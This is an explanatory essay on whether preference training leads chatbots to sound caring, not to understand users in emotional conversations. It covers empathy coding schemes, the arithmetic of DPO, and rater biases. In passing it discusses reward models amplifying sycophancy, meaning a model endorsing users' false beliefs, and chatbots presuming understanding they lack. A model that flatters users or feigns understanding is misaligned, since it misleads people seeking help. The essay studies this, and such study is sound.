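# Does preference training reward sounding caring over understanding the user's situation?

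## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write a reply piece by piece by predicting what text should come next. Before releasing a model, a developer usually puts it through preference training, in which raters compare possible replies to the same message and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they chose. This training may bias how a chatbot answers somebody who is frightened or miserable. Anyone can recognise a kind sentence at a glance, but a reply that tries to find out what is wrong takes the person more effort to answer and may help only later in the conversation, or not at all. Raters who judge single replies on the spot may therefore prefer the kind sentence, and a model trained on their choices may come to sound caring even when it has very little information about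 the person it is answering.

Plenty of people are on the receiving end. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, going by a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Among the young the habit seems to be growing fast. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. (The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't compare directly.)

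### One message, four replies

Suppose someone types this late at night: "They moved me to a different team last month and I've barely slept since. My partner keeps telling me it's a good thing. I don't know what's wrong with me." Here are four replies a chatbot or a friend might send.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I really feel for you." |
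| Exploratory question | "What goes through your mind when you can't sleep? Are you missing the old team?" |
| Reflection | "Everyone treats the move as good news, and to you it feels like a loss, so you've started to think the problem is you." |
| Advice | "Keep a fixed bedtime, put your phone away an hour before, and ask your new manager for a chat." |

The emotional reaction would fit a message about a divorce as well as one about a failed exam, so it doesn't show how well its writer understood the user's situation.

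The exploratory question is some evidence that the writer read carefully and noticed that the message leaves out why the move hurts. The writer will understand this only if the person answers and the next reply uses the answer. The second condition is easy to forget when looking at a single reply.

The writer took a risk by bringing up loss in the reflection, because the message never mentions it. Stating the guess lets the person correct it ("no, it's my new boss, he scares me"). A reflection that only repeated the message would be safer but would reveal less.

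Advice also rests on an unstated guess, in this case that poor sleep habits are the problem and that the new manager would welcome a chat. If the person lies awake because the manager is a bully, half of the advice is bad, and the reply includes no prompt for the person to say so. But the guess may be right, and some messages are clear enough that a good suggestion is all the person needs.

Advice belongs in the comparison because space in a reply is limited. A chatbot that never asks questions may be filling its replies with tips and offering hardly any sympathy, and a study that compared only sympathy and questions would miss this. Real replies mix the four kinds, often within a sentence or two.

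### Scoring empathy in text

Researchers need a systematic way to measure such differences. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) presented a coding scheme called EPITOME in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, and much later work on chatbots has borrowed it. The scheme separates three mechanisms by which a written reply can communicate empathy. A coder scores each mechanism 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong, so a reply's total ranges from 0 to 6. The examples below all answer the same post, from someone about to have an anxiety attack.

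| Mechanism | Definition | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expressing warmth, compassion or concern felt on reading the post | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Conveying a grasp of what the person feels or is going through, as worked out from the post | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asking about feelings and experiences that the post does not state | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

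Strength here means specificity more than intensity. The question about feeling alone is stronger than "What happened?", which could follow any post, because it names something the person replying suspects. A reply that consists only of advice or information scores 0 on all three mechanisms.

Interpretations are the nearest thing in EPITOME to what counsellors call reflections, though the two don't coincide. A peer who writes about having anxiety attacks too earns a strong interpretation, and a counsellor would not count that as a reflection. (Counselling research has manuals of its own for this, among them the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, and the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, or MISC.)

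The researchers trained eight crowdworkers by phone and with feedback on practice posts. The crowdworkers then applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is decent for such a subjective judgement. On TalkLife, 48% of the replies contained some emotional reaction, 27% some exploration and 22% some interpretation. So ordinary people, without any preference training, offered sympathy far more often than they asked questions.

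Exploration is hard to count because some questions don't explore anything. The program that Sharma and colleagues trained on this data made errors on sentences like "Do you want to talk?", which is a question but not an exploration. Their paper also presents "Have you considered trying mindful meditation?" as an exploration in a rewritten reply, although by the definition above it looks much more like advice phrased as a question. Any study that measures curiosity by counting question marks will include many questions like these.

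A model could switch entirely from asking to sympathising without changing its total score, because three of the four sample replies (the emotional reaction, the question and the reflection) would each earn about 2 points. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) uses a different definition of empathy. Its codebook puts sympathy ("I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way") in a separate category, as recognition from the outside that need not involve full understanding. A reply counts as empathy only if it names the person's emotions, demonstrates an understanding of them, or gently probes for what the person has left unsaid. "What happened?" and "I understand how you feel" don't meet that definition, but EPITOME gives each a point. Two studies that call a chatbot "empathic" can therefore be measuring rather different things, and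 only the separate scores are of much use for this question.

### Sounding caring, seeming to understand, and understanding

Psychologists have long distinguished affective empathy (responding emotionally to another person's state) from cognitive empathy (working out what that state is). *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) notes that someone may respond with feeling without fully understanding the situation, or recognise distress but offer no support. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written reply can likewise identify a user's feeling correctly but convey no warmth, or sound warm but misread the situation. When asked what empathy is, chatbot users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also treated understanding, resonating and caring as separate things, and they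 associated insightful follow-up questions with understanding.

Questions, like expressions of sympathy, can be for show, so asking them doesn't necessarily reflect an understanding of the user's situation. Users can report whether they *felt* understood, but that is distinct from both the warmth of a response and its accuracy.

*PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational system that estimates a user's emotions as they talk. Participants said they felt understood when the system clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before advising. Fourteen valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, though one found that the questions were not on "the right track". Participants rated how well the system understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but those ratings bore little relation to how far off its numerical estimates were. This shows that feeling understood is poor evidence that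 such estimates are accurate. It doesn't show that participants were fooled, because they never saw the estimates, and a number for somebody's mood measures little of what it takes to understand their life.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a related worry about clarifying questions in general. Answering them may make people feel that the system has understood them, and so less inclined to check what it tells them next, even where errors remain.

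Asking questions is only one way to understand someone's situation. A long message may already contain enough information, and another question would then make the person repeat themselves. A reflection can get the same information by offering a guess for the person to correct. But in *PAIR*, sessions in which users corrected the system ended with a mean change in mood of −0.273, compared with +0.559 in sessions without corrections. Misunderstanding may have soured those sessions, or people whose sessions were going badly may have been readier to object; the comparison doesn't show which. Either way, the moments when a misreading comes to light are not especially pleasant, which is a reason to doubt that ratings of how pleasant a conversation was will favour them.

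### How preference training works

A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous corpus, then trains it further on examples of instructions and good answers. Preference training comes after that. van Duijn and colleagues give the standard methods, which in outline go like this:

1. The developer takes a message, such as the one about the new team, and has the model generate two or more replies to it. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the replies differ.
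2. A rater reads the replies and chooses the better one, or ranks them. Over many messages the choices pile up into a dataset of preferred and rejected replies.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses this dataset to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score meant to predict what raters would choose. The chatbot then generates fresh replies, and training adjusts it towards those with higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves, making each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.
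4. The chatbot's habits shift. If raters tended to choose the sympathetic reply over the question, the model becomes more likely to sympathise and less likely to ask, including with people whose messages no rater ever read.

A bias toward sympathy over inquiry can emerge from thousands of separate choices, each made for its own reasons, even if nobody decides that sympathy is better. How much training then amplifies this bias depends on the method and its settings.

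The raters may be paid annotators, users who pick between two replies or press a thumbs-up button, or experts the developer recruits for a particular subject. They may also be other models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing use of AI feedback, in which a stronger model supplies the preferences, because human judgements are slow to collect. Companies seldom publish their whole training procedure, so outsiders usually can't tell what mix of raters was used to train a given chatbot.

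A rater usually sees the conversation so far and the candidate replies, and judges them immediately. A paid annotator is typically reading about someone else's problem, so if a reply asks a good question, the annotator can't answer it. Users rating their own conversations do know the situation, but they still vote before anyone can know whether the reply helped. Training in what to look for also makes a difference. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked lay people and clinically trained annotators to judge emotional-support replies. When both clinically trained annotators saw a reply endorsing the user's own framing of events, the lay majority saw it only 60% of the time. Those raters were evaluating a finished model, not training one, but lay people often rate replies for training too.

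### Four questions in one

"Does preference training reward sounding caring over understanding?" bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

One question is which helper behaviours benefit people. The test is whether people are less distressed or have changed their behaviour some time afterwards. If sympathy helped more than questions do, raters would be right to prefer it, and there would be little reason to object to training on their preferences.

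Another question is which replies raters choose when sympathy, questions, reflections and advice compete. TalkLife offers an early hint, since a "like" there is a sort of vote. Sharma and colleagues ran their program over 235,000 exchanges and found that replies with strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes from the person seeking help than replies with none, but 47% more replies. People naturally respond to a question by answering it, so the missing likes may not reflect dislike. Training that counted only likes would still teach a model to stop asking questions.

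Another question is how deployed models respond when someone brings them a problem. Researchers can settle this with transcripts if they code sympathy, advice and real exploration of the problem separately and, ideally, follow the conversation past the first reply.

The last term is cause, which is the hardest to establish. A chatbot that sympathises readily and seldom asks questions might have learned this from the text it was first trained on (the TalkLife peers leaned that way unaided), from the example answers in the next stage of training, or from a developer's standing instruction to be warm. Showing that preference training caused it requires comparing the same model before and after that training, or comparing copies trained on different preferences with everything else held fixed.

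## Why ratings could favour sympathy over questions

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in behaviour, so a chatbot can stop asking questions even if raters only mildly dislike them. It is less clear why raters would dislike them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which point more towards a chatbot that gives a lot of advice than towards a sympathetic one.

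### How a slight preference becomes a habit

To turn raters' choices into a reward model's scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for rating competitors from the results of paired contests:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two replies to the same message, P(a beats b) is the probability that a rater prefers a, and r(a) and r(b) are the replies' scores, or rewards. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The developer trains the reward model to give scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

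The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the chatbot could wander into kinds of text where the reward model's scores mean little, or settle on one high-scoring answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the model that strikes the best balance:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

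Here x is the message and any conversation before it, and y is a possible reply. The starting or "reference" model gives reply y with probability π_ref(y|x), and the ideally trained model gives it with probability π*(y|x). The reward r(x, y) now includes the message because the same reply can suit one message and not another. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all possible replies, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1.

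The exponential arises because the penalty measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The developer wants to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this into a constant minus β times the divergence from π*. This expression is highest when the model equals π*. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, so what follows applies to it as well.

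When we divide the formula for one reply by the formula for another, Z(x) cancels, and the odds between the two replies change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first reply's reward minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(gap) is the odds that raters prefer the first reply to the second. Training therefore multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

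Suppose replies without a question win 53.5% of comparisons against replies with one, which is the 7-point margin found in one dataset. The odds of winning are then 1.15 to 1, and the reward gap is about 0.14. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, training divides the odds of asking a question by 1.15 to the tenth power, or about 4. A model that asked a question in 30% of its replies (odds of 0.43 to 1) would ask in about 10% after training (odds of about 0.11 to 1).

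| β | Odds of asking fall by a factor of | Share of replies that ask (30% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 2.5% |

Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for a summarising task, so a developer's choice of setting can matter as much as the raters' opinion.

This idealised illustration assumes a perfect reward model, training that reaches the optimum, a single reward for all the replies that ask, and the same gap on every message. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose raters prefer the reply without a question 65% of the time on half of all messages, and only 42% of the time on the other half. The average is still 53.5%. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of message apart, then at β = 0.1 the chatbot practically stops asking on the first kind and asks in about 92% of its replies to the second. Overall,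 it asks in 46% of replies, up from 30%. So a small average preference for replies without questions doesn't determine whether training makes the chatbot ask more or less often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's replies that show it have a higher exponential term, on average, than its other replies. With light training, it is enough to compare average rewards. With heavy training, a few very high-scoring replies can reverse the result. A few very highly rated questions could therefore, in principle, make asking more common even if questions score lower on average, provided the starting model sometimes produces them.

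To test the prediction, they took many factual prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of replies grew, and fell on the rest. These results are good support for the arithmetic, but the experiment didn't test the premise that raters dislike questions.

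### The benefit of a question comes a turn later

Suppose the person who has barely slept since changing teams either misses their old colleagues or is afraid of the new manager. A reply based on a guess is worth 8 to them if the guess is right and 2 if it is wrong. Asking first and then giving the reply that fits is worth 7, because the effort and delay of the extra turn take away one point.

If the guess is right with probability p, guessing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p points on average. That exceeds the 7 points for asking only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the two possibilities are equally likely, guessing is worth 5 points, 2 fewer than asking.

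A rater who sees only the first turn doesn't see that benefit, because it comes with a later reply that nobody has written yet. A conscientious rater could imagine that reply and give the question credit for it, so the bias isn't inevitable. But the rater can already see the guess, and one who happens to share it will probably value it at the full 8.

The training method has the same short horizon. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual set-up as a contextual bandit, in which the model produces a whole reply, receives a reward, and the episode ends. So a model that opens with a question gets no extra reward if the conversation goes well afterwards.

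Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that chatbots often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request because their training relies on ratings of single turns. In a related experiment, they had a reward model trained on single-turn preferences rank clarifying questions to factual queries, then trained three chatbots on the rankings. The accuracy of the eventual answers, on a scale to 100, rose from 25.9 to 28.3 for one chatbot and from 28.8 to 29.5 for another, but fell from 31.5 to 30.9 for the third. Training on labels that took the next turn into account worked better. Single-turn scores seem to be a poor guide to which questions are useful, at least for trivia. The experiment ranked questions only against other questions, so it doesn't show how a question would score against a sympathetic reply.

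A shopping experiment provides better evidence that immediate ratings can miss what matters. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one sales chatbot on the immediate preferences of simulated customers, and another on preferences the simulated customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then used one of the chatbots to find out about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. They rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After the buyers learned whether the product did what they needed, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71.

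The first chatbot made grossly false claims about the products, and the buyers found out within minutes. But someone who gets sleep tips when the problem is a bullying manager may never connect the bad week that follows with the chatbot's reply. That makes late feedback even less likely in emotional support, though the study did not examine emotional support. Liang and colleagues' theoretical point applies more easily there. A rater who judges a reply before seeing its results relies on a forecast that the reply has already influenced, as when a confident list of sleep tips makes sleep look like the problem.

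Judging replies over a short horizon puts questions at a disadvantage to any reply whose value is immediately visible. Advice fits that description at least as well as "I'm so sorry", so none of this favours sympathy in particular.

### Warmth shows on the page

Sympathy has a more specific advantage, which is that a rater can see warmth in the reply itself. Judging whether the reply shows an accurate understanding of the person requires facts about them, and a paid annotator has only the message. A reply that names a feeling of loss reads equally well whether it is right or wrong about that feeling.

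Raters who can't check the substance of a response have to judge it on something else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a settled preference, because people asked to choose will make one up on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. In the two datasets they examined, the resulting errors leaned in particular directions, so averaging thousands of ratings would not remove them. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These were mostly judgements about harm and values, so they don't show which way ratings of emotional support might lean, but a warm opening line is the sort of cue that a rater without a settled preference could rely on.

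*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether raters rely more on surface qualities, such as style, tone, length and formatting, when they lack context. The study took vague queries, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and added invented background about the user as follow-up questions and answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). Some raters saw this background and others didn't. All of them chose between two replies and explained why. The share of reasons that concerned surface qualities was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when raters saw the background.

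The shift fits the visibility mechanism, but it is modest and has another possible explanation. Before choosing, the raters with background had to check each reply against every item of it, which alone would steer anyone towards content. Their reasons also changed more than their verdicts. When the models had written their replies without the background, human raters who saw it still preferred the same model in all three pairs. "Surface matters" also includes more than tone, so the result doesn't show how much of the shift concerned warmth.

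Shapira and colleagues suggest a related reason for raters to like agreement: an agreeing reply may seem more supportive or face-saving, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. If so, raters may be rewarding what they see as kindness to the user. They would then favour sympathetic replies for the same reason, and would favour questions less unless they saw asking as kind.

### Raters outside the conversation

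People often think it kind when someone asks them questions, so a good question can itself be a form of sympathy. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) had strangers chat in pairs and told some of them to ask many questions and others to ask few. The partners liked the frequent askers more, especially those who followed up on what the partner had just told them. They also rated the frequent askers as more responsive, a measure that combines listening, understanding, validation and care.

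Huang and colleagues predicted that onlookers wouldn't share this liking for people who ask questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Asking Questions Increases Likability*, another group read transcripts of around 170 of the conversations and actually preferred the people who asked fewer questions. Paid annotators are in much the same position as these readers, because no one in the exchange is taking an interest in them.

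The comparison between strangers' chats and chatbot conversations is suggestive but loose. In a chat between strangers, the person who asks less tends to talk more about themselves, and readers may have preferred the people they learned more about. A chatbot has no personal life to describe, but it can offer information instead of asking a question, which again suggests that raters would favour advice. The strangers were also getting to know each other, and none of them had come for help.

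(Two disputes surround this research. One co-author, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fraud over other papers; the remaining four told Many Co-Authors, a project on the origins of the data in Gino's joint papers, that Gino had no part in collecting the data for this one. Separately, Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed a speed-dating study from the same paper and drew different conclusions, to which Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues replied in *It helps to ask* that the critics had tested the wrong variables. That quarrel concerns the dates more than the experiment with readers.)

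Replacing outside raters with users who rate their own conversations may not help much. Help-seekers on TalkLife were judging replies to their own posts, and they too gave fewer likes to exploratory replies. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if users rate replies to their own prompts than if independent raters do, because people favour replies that match what they already believe. For example, someone who has decided "I don't know what's wrong with me" may not like a chatbot asking whether anything is wrong.

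Developers also vary in how much they rely on outside raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they differ strikingly in whom they recruit and what they tell raters to look for, and they often explain their reasons only partly or not at all. An instruction to prefer a question whenever the message leaves out something important might undo much of the bias that comes from rating someone else's conversation.

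### A taste for complete answers

Raters may also prefer a reply that completes the task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators choose complete but presumptuous answers over a clarifying question, which is incomplete by design. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two related errors in preference data. Longer answers look more helpful, and raters pick fluent answers that are wrong. Both errors work against a good question, which is usually short and openly shows that the writer doesn't know something.

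A preference for complete answers would count against sympathy as well as questions. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is even shorter than most questions, and it also leaves the request unanswered. A rater with this preference would choose a five-point plan for better sleep over either of them. On its own, then, the preference is a reason to expect more advice, but not more sympathy.

Even if raters mainly reward advice, training may still favour sympathy over questions, because sympathy is easier to combine with advice. Raters compare whole replies, and a sentence of condolence can go before any list of tips without interfering with it. But if the chatbot asks what goes through your mind at night and then recommends a fixed bedtime before you can answer, the question looks like a formality. Training would therefore probably produce replies that open with a kind line and go straight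 on to the advice. Someone who compared only sympathy with questions in such replies would conclude that raters prize sympathy, when they were mostly rewarding the tips.

A rival account gives less weight to raters' tastes. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, note that developers train chatbots to follow instructions, whereas people in conversation first make sure they have understood each other. They hypothesise that training chatbots this way, including having them imitate example answers before raters compare any, leads them to presume an understanding they haven't established. If the examples are nearly all answers rather than questions, a model can lose the tendency to ask even before preference training begins.

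### When raters are right to mark a question down

Many questions deserve their low ratings. Answering takes effort, and someone writing late at night after weeks of bad sleep may have little to spare. Questions can also be intrusive. Huang and colleagues list fear of seeming rude, intrusive or incompetent among the reasons people hold back from asking. Their participants underestimated how welcome questions are between strangers making small talk, but a question about someone's marriage is more personal. Shaikh and colleagues, who want chatbots to ask more, concede that a system that constantly checks its understanding would be irritating.

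These drawbacks quickly change the result of the two-turn example, which assumed that everybody answers. Suppose a quarter of people don't answer and leave with something worth 2. Asking is then worth 5.75 on average instead of 7, and guessing is better if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. An experienced helper reading a detailed message may well guess right more often than that. Even Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to teach models to ask, designed their method to favour a direct answer when it served users as well as a clarifying question.

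Raters may be marking down bad questions rather than all questions. "Can you tell me more?" could follow any message, and a rater could reasonably prefer a specific, sensible suggestion. A reward model might learn this distinction and push a chatbot to ask fewer, better questions. But from the same ratings, it might learn only that question marks go with lower ratings, and push the chatbot to stop asking.

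The same arithmetic favours asking first when a wrong guess is dangerous. If missing the real problem leaves the person at −10 instead of 2, and everybody answers the question, asking is better unless the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues write that at any indication of suicidal thoughts, a professional asks clarifying questions to assess the risk, because a wrong assumption can put someone in hospital unnecessarily. Preferring a direct answer would be a mistake here, even for a rater who is right to prefer one about sleep, and the two situations can be hard to tell apart from a short message.

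## How counselling researchers code what a helper says

A rater who picks the better of two replies doesn't have to explain why, but coders in counselling research use a manual to label each part of what a counsellor said in a recorded session. Two of these manuals distinguish sympathy from understanding unusually clearly.

Both manuals, MISC and MITI, come from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style for people with mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. An MI counsellor uses open questions and reflections to draw out the client's own reasons for changing, and avoids arguing or lecturing. Researchers who test MI code recordings of sessions to check whether the counsellors in a trial practised it. The Center on Alcoholism, Substance Abuse, and Addictions (CASAA) at the University of New Mexico publishes both manuals. MISC is longer and covers everything the counsellor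 and the client say. According to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, MITI coding takes only one pass through 20 minutes of a session because it leaves out what clients say about changing.

### What MITI measures

The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) combines overall impressions with simple counts. A coder gives the whole segment four "global" scores from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down. "Change talk" is anything the client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk" is anything the client says against it.

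| Global score | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | A consistent effort to deepen the client's change talk | Ignoring change talk, or doing nothing but educating the client |
| Softening sustain talk | A consistent effort to move away from sustain talk | Drawing out the client's arguments for staying the same |
| Partnership | Letting the client's contributions substantially shape the session | Acting as the expert for most of it |
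| Empathy | Grasping what the client means but hasn't said | Paying little or no attention to the client's perspective |

The average of the first two is the "technical" score, and the average of the last two is the "relational" score.

Only the empathy score directly measures understanding, and the score for softening sustain talk can conflict with it. A counsellor who stays curious about why someone wants to go on drinking may get a 1 for softening sustain talk, while a lack of curiosity about those reasons is one of the examples given for a 4. This scoring makes sense when the client has come to cut down and the counsellor wants to build momentum, but it is a poor measure of how well a chatbot understands why somebody drinks. A high overall MITI score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the helper understands the person's situation well.

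The coder counts ten behaviours. Open and closed questions get the same code. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis. If a client rages about someone else's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. Three more codes cover affirming a specific strength or effort, seeking the client's collaboration, and emphasising that the choice is the client's own. The remaining four are giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, and confronting.

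Advice is usually coded as persuading, which is discouraged in MI, but it gets a different code if the client has given permission. A counsellor can ask for permission, or phrase the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. A client who asks directly what to do has already given permission, so a chatbot that advises someone who asked for advice is not going against MI.

Two ratios summarise the counts:

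R:Q = (simple reflections + complex reflections) / questions

%CR = complex reflections / (simple reflections + complex reflections)

Moyers and colleagues suggest these thresholds for judging a counsellor:

| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections (%CR) | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions (R:Q) | 1:1 | 2:1 |

The thresholds rest on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues warned that no validity data yet supported them, but thought the evidence was good enough to keep the two reflection thresholds from earlier versions. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI for vets, still lists 4.2.1 as the latest version and attributes the thresholds to expert consensus. A chatbot that meets them has met a professional convention, which has some value, but nobody derived the thresholds from client outcomes.

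### Where sympathy goes

Moyers and colleagues instruct coders to rate empathy independently of sympathy, warmth and support, so a brisk counsellor who understands the client perfectly can score 5 while a tender one who hasn't grasped the problem scores 1. The separation isn't quite complete, because one example of a 4 is telling clients that their experiences are normal, which many people would hear as comfort.

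Sympathetic statements like "I know it's really hard to stop smoking" get no code either. Earlier versions of MITI counted them as affirmations, but version 4 does not. General praise like "You did great!" also gets no code, because an affirmation has to name something specific about the client. Moyers and colleagues remark that even proper affirmations are fairly "inexpensive" for the counsellor. A chatbot can produce kind remarks even more easily. Coders typically stop counting affirmations after two or three repetitions.

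Houck, Moyers and colleagues, in *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, treat the empathy score in much the same way. They note that a counsellor may work very hard to understand a client without being especially warm, or may be invested in helping without making much effort to understand. Warmth can show up in a separate score for acceptance, though coders look mainly for unconditional respect there.

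But MISC coders have to label nearly everything the counsellor says, so they need a category for sympathy. One of the 17 counsellor categories, "support", covers sympathetic, compassionate or understanding comments, as well as agreement. Examples include "That must have been difficult", "I'm here to help you with this" and "You've got a point there." Houck and colleagues compare support to a hug, and affirmation to a pat on the back.

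Support counts as "MI-consistent" behaviour, along with affirmations, open questions, reflections, emphasising the client's control, and advice or concern offered with permission. The "MI-inconsistent" behaviours are confronting, giving orders, warning, and offering advice or concern without permission. Closed questions belong to neither group. A common summary score is the number of MI-consistent behaviours divided by the total number in both groups.

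A counsellor who only sympathised for a whole session would therefore be 100% MI-consistent, but should get a very low empathy score. MISC's empathy score separates understanding from sounding caring, while its measure of MI-consistent behaviour combines them. If a study reports only that MI-consistent behaviour was associated with better results for clients, readers can't tell whether reflections or sympathy explains the association.

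### A coded example

Suppose a helper sends four replies to the person in the earlier example, who has barely slept since changing teams. After the first reply, the person says that they miss the old team and that the new manager berated them in front of everyone on Monday. After the second, they mention that they wrote down what happened. After the third, they say they aren't sure about going to HR and ask what the helper would do.

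| Reply | What the helper says | MITI | MISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm so sorry you're going through this." | No code | Support |
| 1 | "What goes through your mind when you can't sleep?" | Question | Open question |
| 2 | "You miss your old team." | No separate code | Simple reflection |
| 2 | "Had she ever done that before?" | Question | Closed question |
| 2 | "And now you go to bed dreading what she'll do next." | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
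| 3 | "You got it all down on paper while you were exhausted, and that took determination." | Affirm | Affirm |
| 3 | "You should take it to HR." | Persuade | Advise without permission |
| 4 | "You're afraid a complaint would only make her worse." | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
| 4 | "I'd start by talking to her alone." | Persuade with permission | Advise with permission |

The simple reflection in the second reply is missing from the MITI column because a MITI coder gives each code at most once per uninterrupted turn, and if a turn has both simple and complex reflections, the coder counts only a complex one. MISC has no such limit.

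Under MITI, the helper therefore has two reflections and two questions, an R:Q of 1:1, which meets the threshold for fair. Both reflections are complex, so %CR is 100%, well above the threshold for good. Under MISC, the helper has three reflections and two questions, an R:Q of 1.5:1, and a %CR of 67%. Seven remarks are MI-consistent (one support, one affirmation, one open question, three reflections and one piece of requested advice) and one is inconsistent, so the MI-consistent share is 7/8, or 88%. The ratios in the two columns differ even though the helper's words are the same, so comparing a ratio from one manual with a ratio from the other means little.

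If the helper adds "I'm so sorry" to the start of the other three replies as well, no MITI number changes, but the MI-consistent share in MISC rises to 10/11, or 91%. If the helper instead cuts the question about whether the manager had done this before, the MITI ratio rises from 1:1 (fair) to 2:1 (good).

(No coder should give this exchange global scores. Moyers and colleagues find them harder to judge in sessions shorter than ten minutes, and suggest using only the counts for sessions of two to five minutes. Plenty of conversations with chatbots are no longer than that.)

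### Why reflections should outnumber questions

A helper can improve by asking less, because a question mainly shows the client what the helper wants to know, while a reflection shows what the helper has understood and lets the client correct it. Moyers and colleagues give an example in which a client complains that her mother wants independence but telephones four times a day. "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a complex reflection, and "Are you having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants?" is a question. Both contain the same guess, but the counsellor commits to it only in the statement.

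Questions also let the helper decide what the conversation is about. A long run of fact-finding questions can lower the partnership score, and both manuals use asking only for information as a standard example of the lowest empathy score. Houck and colleagues add that high empathy requires more than asking questions. They still count open questions as MI-consistent, and in MITI, insightful questions that build on earlier listening are one sign of high empathy.

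If preference training taught a chatbot to replace its condolences with three questions per reply, it would sound more curious, but by MI's standards it might understand people no better. If training cut the number of questions, that could be an improvement if reflections replaced them or a loss if tips did, so researchers would need to count reflections as well as questions to tell which had happened.

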